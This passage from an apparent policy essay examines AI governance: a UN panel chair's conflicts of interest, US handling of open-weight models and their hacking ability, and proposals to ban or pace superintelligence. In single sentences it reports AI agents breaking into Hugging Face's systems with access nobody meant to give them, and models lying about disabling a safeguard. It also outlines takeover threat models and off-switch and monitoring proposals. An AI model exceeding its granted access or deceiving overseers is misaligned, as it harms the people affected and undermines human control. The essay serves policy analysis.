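In the panel's press release, Bengio said the incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". He was speaking as co-chair, but this claim is also the premise of his own proposal. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that in July the panel had quoted him as saying that science cannot guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Readers cannot easily tell whether such statements represent the panel's 40 experts or only Bengio.

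There are good reasons to let Bengio both chair the report and campaign for his own position. A chair with no opinion about agents has probably not thought much about them. If governments excluded campaigners, they might get chairs who have the same preferences but keep quiet about them, which Pielke calls stealth advocacy. Bengio publishes his views under his own name, and the safety report lists LawZero among his affiliations. Douglas argues that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable results of what they say. Her argument could extend to what they leave out, so an expert who expects a disaster may have a duty to warn people, even if a mandate keeps the warning out of the official text.

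The safety report gives little sign that Bengio has abused his position. It barely mentions non-agentic AI, it cites experts who dismiss the extinction scenarios, and sceptics such as Narayanan advised on it. When he discussed the report in Delhi, he said AI must become much more reliable before people can safely give agents passwords and internet access. This warning is conditional and noticeably milder than his own paper.

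A chair's influence is harder to see in the choice of subjects. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition leaves them out to focus on risks from the most advanced systems, the field in which Bengio campaigns. He attributes the change to extensive consultation and to the UN panel's wider coverage. That explanation is reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell what another chair would have done. He soon became co-chair of the UN panel too, and its first brief was about agents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson ask why the panel chose that case. The incident was serious enough to explain the choice, though the choice also suited Bengio.

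LawZero gives him an interest in the outcome. It is a non-profit with no shareholders, but it will probably attract more money and talent if governments come to believe that the usual way of training agents is unsafe. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel left unclear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Researchers have tested in experiments how much trust experts lose by advocating, but an interest in a particular solution is a separate reason for caution.

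Bengio helped to lead the safety report, the UN brief and the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, also worked on the safety report. A minister who reads about the dangers of agents in all three documents may wrongly think that three independent groups have reached the same view.

None of this requires Bengio to give up his opinions or his posts. Another member could present the panel's work on agents, and someone with no connection to LawZero could write any passage that assesses non-agentic AI. He suggested in Delhi that scientists could add a set of policy options to their evidence, with the likely consequences of each and no recommendation. The list could include his own proposal, provided that other people estimated what would be lost by building fewer agents.

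## United States: a neutral risk framework and the decision not to restrict open models

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, wrote a general framework for managing AI risks that does not judge any development path. Another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had to assess one path specifically because the president asked whether the government should restrict open-weight models. In 2024 it advised against restrictions for the time being.

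### Four functions and no limit

NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The agency spent 18 months on the text and worked with more than 240 companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. Because NIST seeks agreement among so many organisations and cannot require any of them to use the framework, it has little reason to condemn what some of them make.

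The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The table applies them to an invented example. A company has trained a programming model that is good at finding flaws in software, and it wants to publish the weights.

| Function | What the organisation does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Assigns responsibility and decides how much risk to accept | The board will not publish a model that can attack more than a third of a set of known flaws |
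| Map | Describes the purpose, the users and the people affected | Small firms could check their own software, and criminals could attack other people's |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks | Testers strip out the safeguards, and the model writes working attacks for 12 flaws out of 40 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead and plans for failures | The result is 30%, so the company publishes |

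The company now knows how dangerous the model is without its safeguards, and who answers for the decision. But NIST prescribes no level of acceptable risk, so the company can judge whether publishing is acceptable only by its own standard. A competitor with the same model and a limit of a quarter would keep its weights private, and both companies would have followed the framework correctly. Each company assesses only its own system, so the question of whether companies in general should publish models that can write attacks never comes up. Criminals could gain ten new tools from ten companies that each stayed within their own limits.

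Applying the NIST framework can still expose a problem with open release itself. The framework's "manage" function calls for organisations to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but a company cannot switch off copies of its model that others have downloaded. A careful board would notice this and might reconsider the release.

NIST also included one rule for stopping, which applies if a system presents an unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring. The organisation should then halt development and deployment until it can manage the risk. The developer decides whether the rule applies, as with the similar rule in the EU's ethics guidelines.

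### Three topics to remove

In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, published that July, the White House told the Commerce Department to have NIST remove all references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST had asked organisations to prioritise diversity in the teams that assess AI risks and to document the environmental impact of training a model. Both recommendations were voluntary, and neither specified what to build.

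In August 2026 NIST's website still carried the 2023 version of the text, with a notice that a revision was in progress.

The administration had an arguable case, since choosing which risks to list takes a value judgement, and American politicians disagree sharply about diversity programmes and what counts as misinformation. An agency that calls its text a consensus might do well to leave such topics out. But deleting them on White House orders is no more neutral than including them, and the original text had at least gone through a long public consultation. In the same plan, the White House directed NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. It also wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". The administration therefore accepted that federal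 agencies could judge the political content of AI, and objected only to the topics NIST had picked.

NIST had not condemned any kind of AI, but it still came under political attack when the administration changed. The damage was limited because the White House ordered an edit to the framework and left its four functions alone. By contrast, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI outright in January 2025. A voluntary framework gives its opponents less to repeal. The framework may have suffered more in credibility, because people who use it as a technical reference now know that a president can have a risk removed from it.

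### The marginal-risk test

The order that Trump revoked had also led to the study of open-weight models. President Biden signed it in October 2023, and it called for policy recommendations, so NTIA, unlike the UN panel, was free to recommend a policy. The agency invited comments, received 332, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

NTIA counted only "marginal" risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add to what would exist anyway. A risk had to meet three conditions. It had to be greater when the weights are public than when the developer keeps them private. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from AI models too small for the order to cover. And future models had to add to the risk from weights people had already downloaded, since no rule could take those back. NTIA wanted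 to avoid treating open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives, and commenters generally agreed with the approach.

The second condition excluded the harm already being done by people who used open-weight models to make sexual images of children and fake nude pictures of real adults. These models were well below the order's size threshold, which NTIA put at 10 billion parameters, so restricting larger ones would not have stopped the abuse. That reasoning is sound for the policy in question, but someone who read only the conclusion might think NTIA had found little harm in open models, when the worst of it was outside the study's scope.

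The threshold was also going out of date. NTIA pointed out that one of Meta's newer models, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed an older one with 70 billion on several benchmarks. The small model did not exist when Biden signed the order, and the order did not cover it.

A less obvious weakness of the third condition is that it can miss danger that builds up over many releases. Suppose every new open model is 10% more dangerous than the one before. After ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times as great, but a regulator who compares each model only with the last would never have found a reason to act, because no single release adds much. NTIA recognized part of the problem when it warned that the existence of other unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release one more. Comparing every model with those available in a fixed year, such as 2024, would solve the rest.

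### Why NTIA chose to monitor

In 2024, NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could already get from the internet. Building such a weapon would also require materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The agency thought future models might give more help, especially if developers trained them on specialised or confidential data.

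The evidence on hacking was less clear. NTIA expected the largest short-term effect to be more convincing fraudulent emails. Criminals could already download free attack tools and might not bother to learn new ones, while defenders could use open models to find and repair flaws. All this evidence came from models that developers had already released, so it was a weak guide to future ones. NTIA admitted that proof of a danger serious enough to justify restrictions "might arise only after" the dangerous models were out. The evidence dilemma is especially severe here because nobody can undo the release of an open model.

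NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of model weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions could make weapons harder to build and slow rival states, but they could also hold back research, including safety research, and drive talent and investment abroad. They would achieve little if other countries kept releasing weights, and some commenters thought they would violate the constitutional right to free speech. Promoting openness would leave the government less able to understand new risks or respond to them.

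NTIA recommended monitoring. It found the evidence insufficient to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. In practice, this favored open release, because companies could keep releasing models while the government monitored them, and no release could be undone. NTIA (2024) was more direct in a fact sheet published with the report, where it described its advice as "in support of making the key components of powerful AI models widely available". The UN panel's publicity later went further than its report in much the same way.

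### Conditions for thinking again

NTIA wanted the government to keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have a set of indicators, each with a threshold, and a set of possible responses. If an indicator crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, officials should consider acting. They could require a licence before release or forbid release. Or they could leave the model unrestricted and control something else, such as the materials needed for a weapon.

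NTIA coined the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. If a closed model gains the ability to write a new kind of attack in January and open models follow in July, the government has six months to notice, decide and make a rule before the ability is permanently available. NTIA also recommended testing some open models before release and publishing as many of the results as possible.

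NTIA conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. The thresholds had not been worked out either, so NTIA had in effect issued a conditional warning without defining the condition.

### Chinese models and a shorter runway

The Trump administration moved from tolerating open models to promoting them. The Action Plan has a section called "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Nextgov/FCW's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025) reported that the administration was relying on such models to help win the global technology race.

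By 2026, however, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

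Britain's AI Security Institute has measured what NTIA calls the runway. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the institute published in July 2026, found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

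The time before open models catch up matters more when closed models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. If open models followed seven months behind, they would reach that level in November, but AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jump.

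Sivesind (2026), in *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding*, reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's restricted model on specific tasks in spotting software flaws. Turning a flaw into a working attack is harder. UK AISI and CAISI tested that skill in another Chinese model, shortly before its weights were due to come out, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The best closed models managed it for 20 flaws on average.

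The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

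NTIA had recommended this kind of monitoring, and the results came out before the planned release date. The institutes described the danger but did not say whether the developer, Moonshot AI, should publish the weights. A few weeks later Z.ai postponed releasing its next model's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company wanted to strengthen its safeguards, but users who have the weights can usually remove them. The delay would be more useful to companies that used it to repair their software.

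Kimi K3 arguably meets all three of NTIA's conditions for hacking. Once the weights are published, its developer can no longer monitor and block misuse. The model can link the steps of an attack without a human expert, which ordinary attack tools cannot do, and it is clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Whether the added risk substantially outweighs the benefits is still a matter of judgement. Even if it does, an American rule on publishing weights would not bind a company in Beijing, so the case for restriction became strongest for models that the United States could not control.

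### The official position in 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. Access is voluntary, and the order explicitly states no intention to license AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm.

The framework for these reviews exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the reviews cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, though open models could face review later if they make a breakthrough. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

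The government therefore examines closed models but exempts open ones, even though only closed models can be withdrawn after release. A reasonable defence of this policy is that the best closed models are more capable, so testing them gives warning of what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA had recommended using closed models in this way, but it had also wanted tests for open models, and the warning becomes less useful as the gap in capability shrinks. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how capable an open model must be to lose its exemption.

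No federal agency seems to have declared the release of model weights harmful in itself, and the AI bills put before Congress in 2026 have not become law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes limits on government purchases and technical measures by American companies, but no general ban on Chinese models as of October. The government encourages American models, within limits. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not include open-weight AI in its August list of 15 critical technologies.

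### The UN panel's table

In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also compared proprietary models, open-weight models, open-source models (which come with some of the material needed to reproduce them) and fully open development. For each, a table lists what is open, how much control outsiders have, and how well the developer can prevent misuse. The panel says outsiders have a medium degree of control with open-weight models, while the developer has almost no power over misuse. It says outsiders have no control with proprietary models, and the developer's power over misuse is at its maximum "but currently insufficient".

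As its mandate requires, the panel gives no verdict. Elsewhere in the report it notes that countries using open-weight models can keep sensitive data at home, and that no foreign company can cut off their access. It also says that developers cannot see how people use such models or step in when someone misuses them. It calls the resulting gap in safety between open and closed models "important to address", but does not say how.

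A minister would learn the main trade-off from this table in a minute, but not how large either side is. The panel doesn't address how much an open model adds to what criminals can already do, which was NTIA's central question. The table also omits price, competition and research. NTIA's longer analysis is more useful for making a decision, and it shows that a body can set out the arguments for every option and still recommend one.

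### A mistake that nobody can undo

The best argument for restriction is that, unlike a ban, a release cannot be undone. AISI writes that publishing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Waiting therefore has value even when the model is probably safe.

Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 100, and that there is a 4% chance it will cause harm worth 500. Publishing at once has an expected value of 100 − 0.04 × 500, or 80. A delay for testing would cost 10 in lost benefits, but would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, in which case the developer would keep it private. The expected value of testing first is 0.96 × 90, or about 86, so the delay is worth it. If the chance of harm were only 1%, publishing at once would be worth 95 and testing first about 89. The two are equal at a chance of about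 2.4%. (The numbers are invented.)

The calculation favours a delay over a permanent ban, and it assumes that the test works and that the delay prevents the harm. If a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, the harm comes anyway and the delay only loses benefits. Hedlin similarly argues that an American ban would leave the world's open models to Chinese developers, whose safeguards may be worse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

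### Who would gain from a ban

Opponents of restriction also argue that a negative verdict in 2024 would have entrenched the few companies that sell access to closed models. NTIA gave weight to this argument and listed shifting market control away from a few large developers as a benefit of open models. Small businesses, universities and hospitals can adapt an open model without paying for every use or sending their data to another company. AISI's price comparison suggests that the savings can be large.

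Events in 2026 strengthened the argument against restricting open models. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest closed models, although a White House official denied that it approves releases. If open models had been illegal, a company refused access would have had few alternatives. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that these three and other companies warned in an open letter that month that "premature restrictions" would undermine competition and push users towards Chinese AI. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal in December.

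These companies have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Meta has released open models for years. But companies that sell access to closed models would profit from a ban on open ones, so motives don't settle the question. The argument about entrenchment is also limited, because few organisations have the money and computing power to train a leading model from scratch, even if open weights let many people use and adapt one. NTIA itself noted that a single popular open model could leave everyone dependent on the same system. The decision not to restrict open models also didn't keep American ones in the lead.

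A narrower verdict would avoid much of the harm to competition. NTIA thought restrictions on particular classes of models might have fewer drawbacks than broad ones. For example, a government could discourage developers from publishing any model that can complete a simulated network attack until software companies have had several months to use it to fix their software. Most small businesses do not need such a model. The rule would still need China's cooperation. Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate more credibly if it had leading open models of its own, because its proposals would then restrict American companies too.

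## Superintelligence: calls for a prohibition and how governments answered

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies openly aim to build it, but neither the UN panel nor the *International AI Safety Report* has said whether they should. In the autumn of 2025, campaigners outside government called for international red lines and, a month later, for a prohibition. By early December 2026 no government had adopted the prohibition, though members of Congress had drafted a bill that would let officials limit how fast AI improves.

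### Two appeals

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) came out on 22 September, during the UN General Assembly. Its lead organisers were Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety. The call urges governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and the total has since passed 300. The signatories include 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state or ministers.

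The signatories are a surprisingly broad group for a call to prohibit something. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and several professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa also signed, less than five months before the General Assembly appointed them to a panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy.

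The call probably attracted so many people because it doesn't commit them to any particular line. The organisers leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" and offer only examples. Some concern uses, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, scoring citizens, or deceiving people into thinking they are talking to a human. Others concern what AI systems can do. One of these would ban the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model GLM-5.2, signed the call. It may sincerely support that ban, but the call doesn't make clear whether the company's own models would violate it.

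The organisers describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree", and states have already agreed to some of their examples in principle. The organisers note that the United States and China have both accepted that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and that all 193 members of UNESCO have rejected social scoring. Starting with such lines makes sense for diplomats, but it would hardly affect what AI companies want to build.

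In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which names a development path. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to end only when there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and when the public strongly supports building it. The institute's reasons range from lost jobs and civil liberties to national security and human extinction, so people could sign for different reasons. The institute also praised AI tools that help solve pressing problems, and the prohibition would not cover them. Tens of thousands of people signed within weeks.

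In an open letter in March 2023, the institute had asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they didn't stop. The 2025 statement sets conditions for ending the prohibition instead of a length of time.

### A prohibition that can end

Signing the Statement requires only the belief that nobody should build superintelligence yet, so a person who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases could sign without contradiction. Someone who wants a permanent ban has to believe that superintelligence would never be worth its dangers, however it was built.

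Invented numbers show how far apart the two positions are. Suppose a controlled superintelligence would do 100 units of good, an uncontrolled one would do 500 units of harm, and the chance of losing control is 10% today. Building now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40, while a permanent ban is worth 0. Suppose also that years of research would cut the risk to 1%, but the delay would halve the value of everything that follows. Waiting is then worth half of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 500, or 47. On these figures, waiting is slightly better than building now, and a permanent ban is by far the worst choice. The ban would be better than building now only if losing control did more than 900 units of harm, and even then waiting would be better. Waiting loses its advantage over a ban if the research never succeeds, because a conditional prohibition would then last as long as a permanent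 one.

The Statement does not specify who decides whether its conditions are met. The scientific condition puts a heavy burden of proof on those who want to build, because a fairly small group of alarmed experts could prevent a "broad consensus" that superintelligence is safe. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a minority, but too large a one for there to be a consensus on safety.

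It is reasonable to make public support a separate condition, because people might not want even a perfectly controllable technology, for example if it would put most of them out of work. Companies could try to meet this condition by advertising.

The first bill in Congress to adopt the campaigners' target went further than they had. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented it on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

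### The case for a halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a fuller argument for stopping. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied the risks of advanced AI since 2000. They expect AI systems to far surpass human experts, and they expect competition to push companies into letting these systems pursue long-term goals with little oversight. Like Bengio, they argue that developers cannot inspect an AI system's goals or reliably choose them, so some systems will probably have goals that conflict with human interests. If such a system were much more capable than people, it could permanently take control from them, and Barnett and Scher think extinction would probably follow. They believe learning to prevent this may take decades, and conclude that governments should halt work on the most advanced AI worldwide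 until researchers have good reason to think it can safely continue.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three others. In a US national project, the American government races to build superintelligence first and then controls everyone else's AI. Under a light touch, private companies carry on much as they do now. Under a threat of sabotage, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to attack them. The table gives Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risks.

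| Plan | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the halt does well partly because the ratings are based on the assumption that governments succeed in enforcing it. Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits, and is "not a complete strategy", since somebody would still have to decide how to resume. They also rely on other authors for the claim that misaligned AI would probably take over, and offer little to persuade readers who reject it.

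Barnett and Scher accept that there is not enough political will for a halt, so they mainly ask for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could build it without first agreeing that superintelligence is harmful, and could also use it against terrorists, so it might appeal to an official who would never sign the Statement. But the United States treated even a scientific panel as a step towards regulation, so it would probably see an off switch as a step towards a halt. Barnett and Scher also concede that a government could abuse the switch, though they think careful design and shared enforcement can reduce the danger.

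### Defining and checking the target

A common objection to prohibiting superintelligence is that nobody can say in advance which project would produce it. If inspectors had to wait for the result, a system that outperforms everyone at everything, they would act too late. A workable law therefore has to forbid something they can check earlier.

Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Defining the ban this way solves the problem of timing, but it could cover far too much. In laboratory experiments, existing models have made false statements to people about disabling a safeguard. If that counts as a capacity to deceive humans, the bill would prohibit products that millions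 of people use, although Casar said it would not pause all AI systems.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict AI training according to the computing power used. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a tenth of the amount at which EU law presumes that a model has systemic risk. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. People could continue to use it under the treaty, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

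Inspectors could check this because advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 of them would need roughly two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but about a week to reach 10²². Someone hiding that few chips could therefore train a model without the required approval, but would struggle to train one that the treaty forbids.

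The treaty's weakness is that algorithms improve each year, so developers can get more capability out of the same amount of computing and a fixed limit allows increasingly dangerous models. Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research that advances towards superintelligence, which they would enforce with interviews and whistleblowers. A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, and it is harder to defend in countries that value free inquiry. They also concede that nobody knows how much computing would be dangerous, and they set the limit low because they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

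A prohibition could define superintelligence in a way that inspectors can check, but any such definition would also forbid a lot of AI that would have been harmless. People who think the chance of extinction is 10% may accept that, but people who think it is one in a million will not.

Some critics of a halt prefer "pacing", or controlling the speed of development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that it would be a blunder for a country to stop and later resume from a worse position. He finds pacing more promising but says "no one knows what that means" in practice. It could mean limits on computing, automated research or release, and each would hurt different companies.

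### Rivals and the race

President Trump made the argument about rivals at the UN in September 2026, the week the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said, adding that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there. If he is right that superintelligence decides who wins, a country that stops developing it while others continue would let a rival win.

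Supporters of a halt partly agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They therefore want a treaty led by the United States and China, with sanctions against countries that refuse to join. They expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks, which is optimistic. Both leading powers would have to trust the inspections, and the United States would have to give up its lead.

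*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American AI development would slow China's too. Chinese companies train their models on the output of American ones and could steal American algorithms, so weaker American models would leave them with less to copy. This is plausible for companies that follow closely, but fails once they can make the next advance themselves.

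In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Like Barnett and Scher's off switch, these tools would make it possible to slow down without committing anyone to do so.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that companies should pace development but rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He has an obvious interest in this view, but it does identify the main disagreement, which is whether developers can learn to control powerful systems while building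 them. Amodei believes they can, while Barnett and Scher think developers have to learn first because they may not survive a serious mistake.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that superintelligence is the right thing to worry about. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change nearly everything. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganise their work around them, which people do slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

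Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI system that is very good at planning still needs money, access and permission before it can do much, and people can refuse to give it these. They would therefore put most effort into resilience, defences that work no matter who builds the AI, such as repairing software faster. They think measures aimed at superintelligence, such as restricting who may build powerful models, could make society less safe by concentrating AI in a few hands.

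If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a governance body that named superintelligence as harmful would forbid many useful systems to prevent an unlikely event. Their account of slow adoption is persuasive for most of the economy but less reassuring about what happens inside AI companies. OpenAI was still training and testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, so the break-in did not depend on customers adopting them. The agents also obtained access that nobody had meant to give them, although Narayanan and Kapoor would probably point out that better security might have stopped them.

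Each side claims that its policy is sensible even if its forecast is wrong. Resilience helps against ordinary criminals as well as rogue AI, and an off switch could be useful against terrorists. Governments could adopt both policies, but the two conflict over open-weight models, because inspectors can't switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### What governments said

The United States answered the *Global Call* two days after its launch, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. A year later, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Less than four weeks before the end-of-2026 deadline, governments had not concluded the agreement that the call's signatories wanted.

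International summits had moved away from limits even before the call. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not commit anyone to build less. The 2024 Seoul summit came closest to a red line. There, 16 companies voluntarily promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

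The meeting at Bletchley Park was called a "Safety Summit", while later ones were called the "Action Summit" (Paris, 2025) and the "Impact Summit" (Delhi, 2026). The Paris declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain still declined to sign it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a general shift at these meetings from safety and governance to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

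No treaty, national law or official scientific report had adopted a prohibition on building superintelligence by early December 2026. The EU's prohibitions cover other things, and its rules for the largest models require developers to manage risks, however capable the models become.

The Trump administration refused to let international bodies control AI, but it took more control of AI at home. Bullock, a legal researcher, describes a "remarkable shift" in the statements of Trump's officials after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. They had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, but then set up voluntary testing of models before release. By December, the White House's SI Force (SI is Trump's abbreviation for superintelligence) had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

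### From oversight to limits on growth

The response in Congress began in July 2026, when Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. According to Lieu's office, the bill would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

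The original FRONTIER Act, also from July, mostly dealt with oversight. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) explains that it would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and license independent organisations to check them. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or deployment of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, as FAI, a think tank, noted. This power applies to individual models and does not define where AI development should stop.

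In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance left of passing anything before the November elections.

The stronger bills came after the elections. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two with Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also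 includes the Sanders–Casar bill.

| Bill | Who checks the models | Main power | Limits on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models | None, and no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | No limit on growth |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards and blocking release | The regulator may require limits on growth |
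| Sanders–Casar bill | A new Department of AI | Approval of plans and of public deployment | Superintelligence banned for good |

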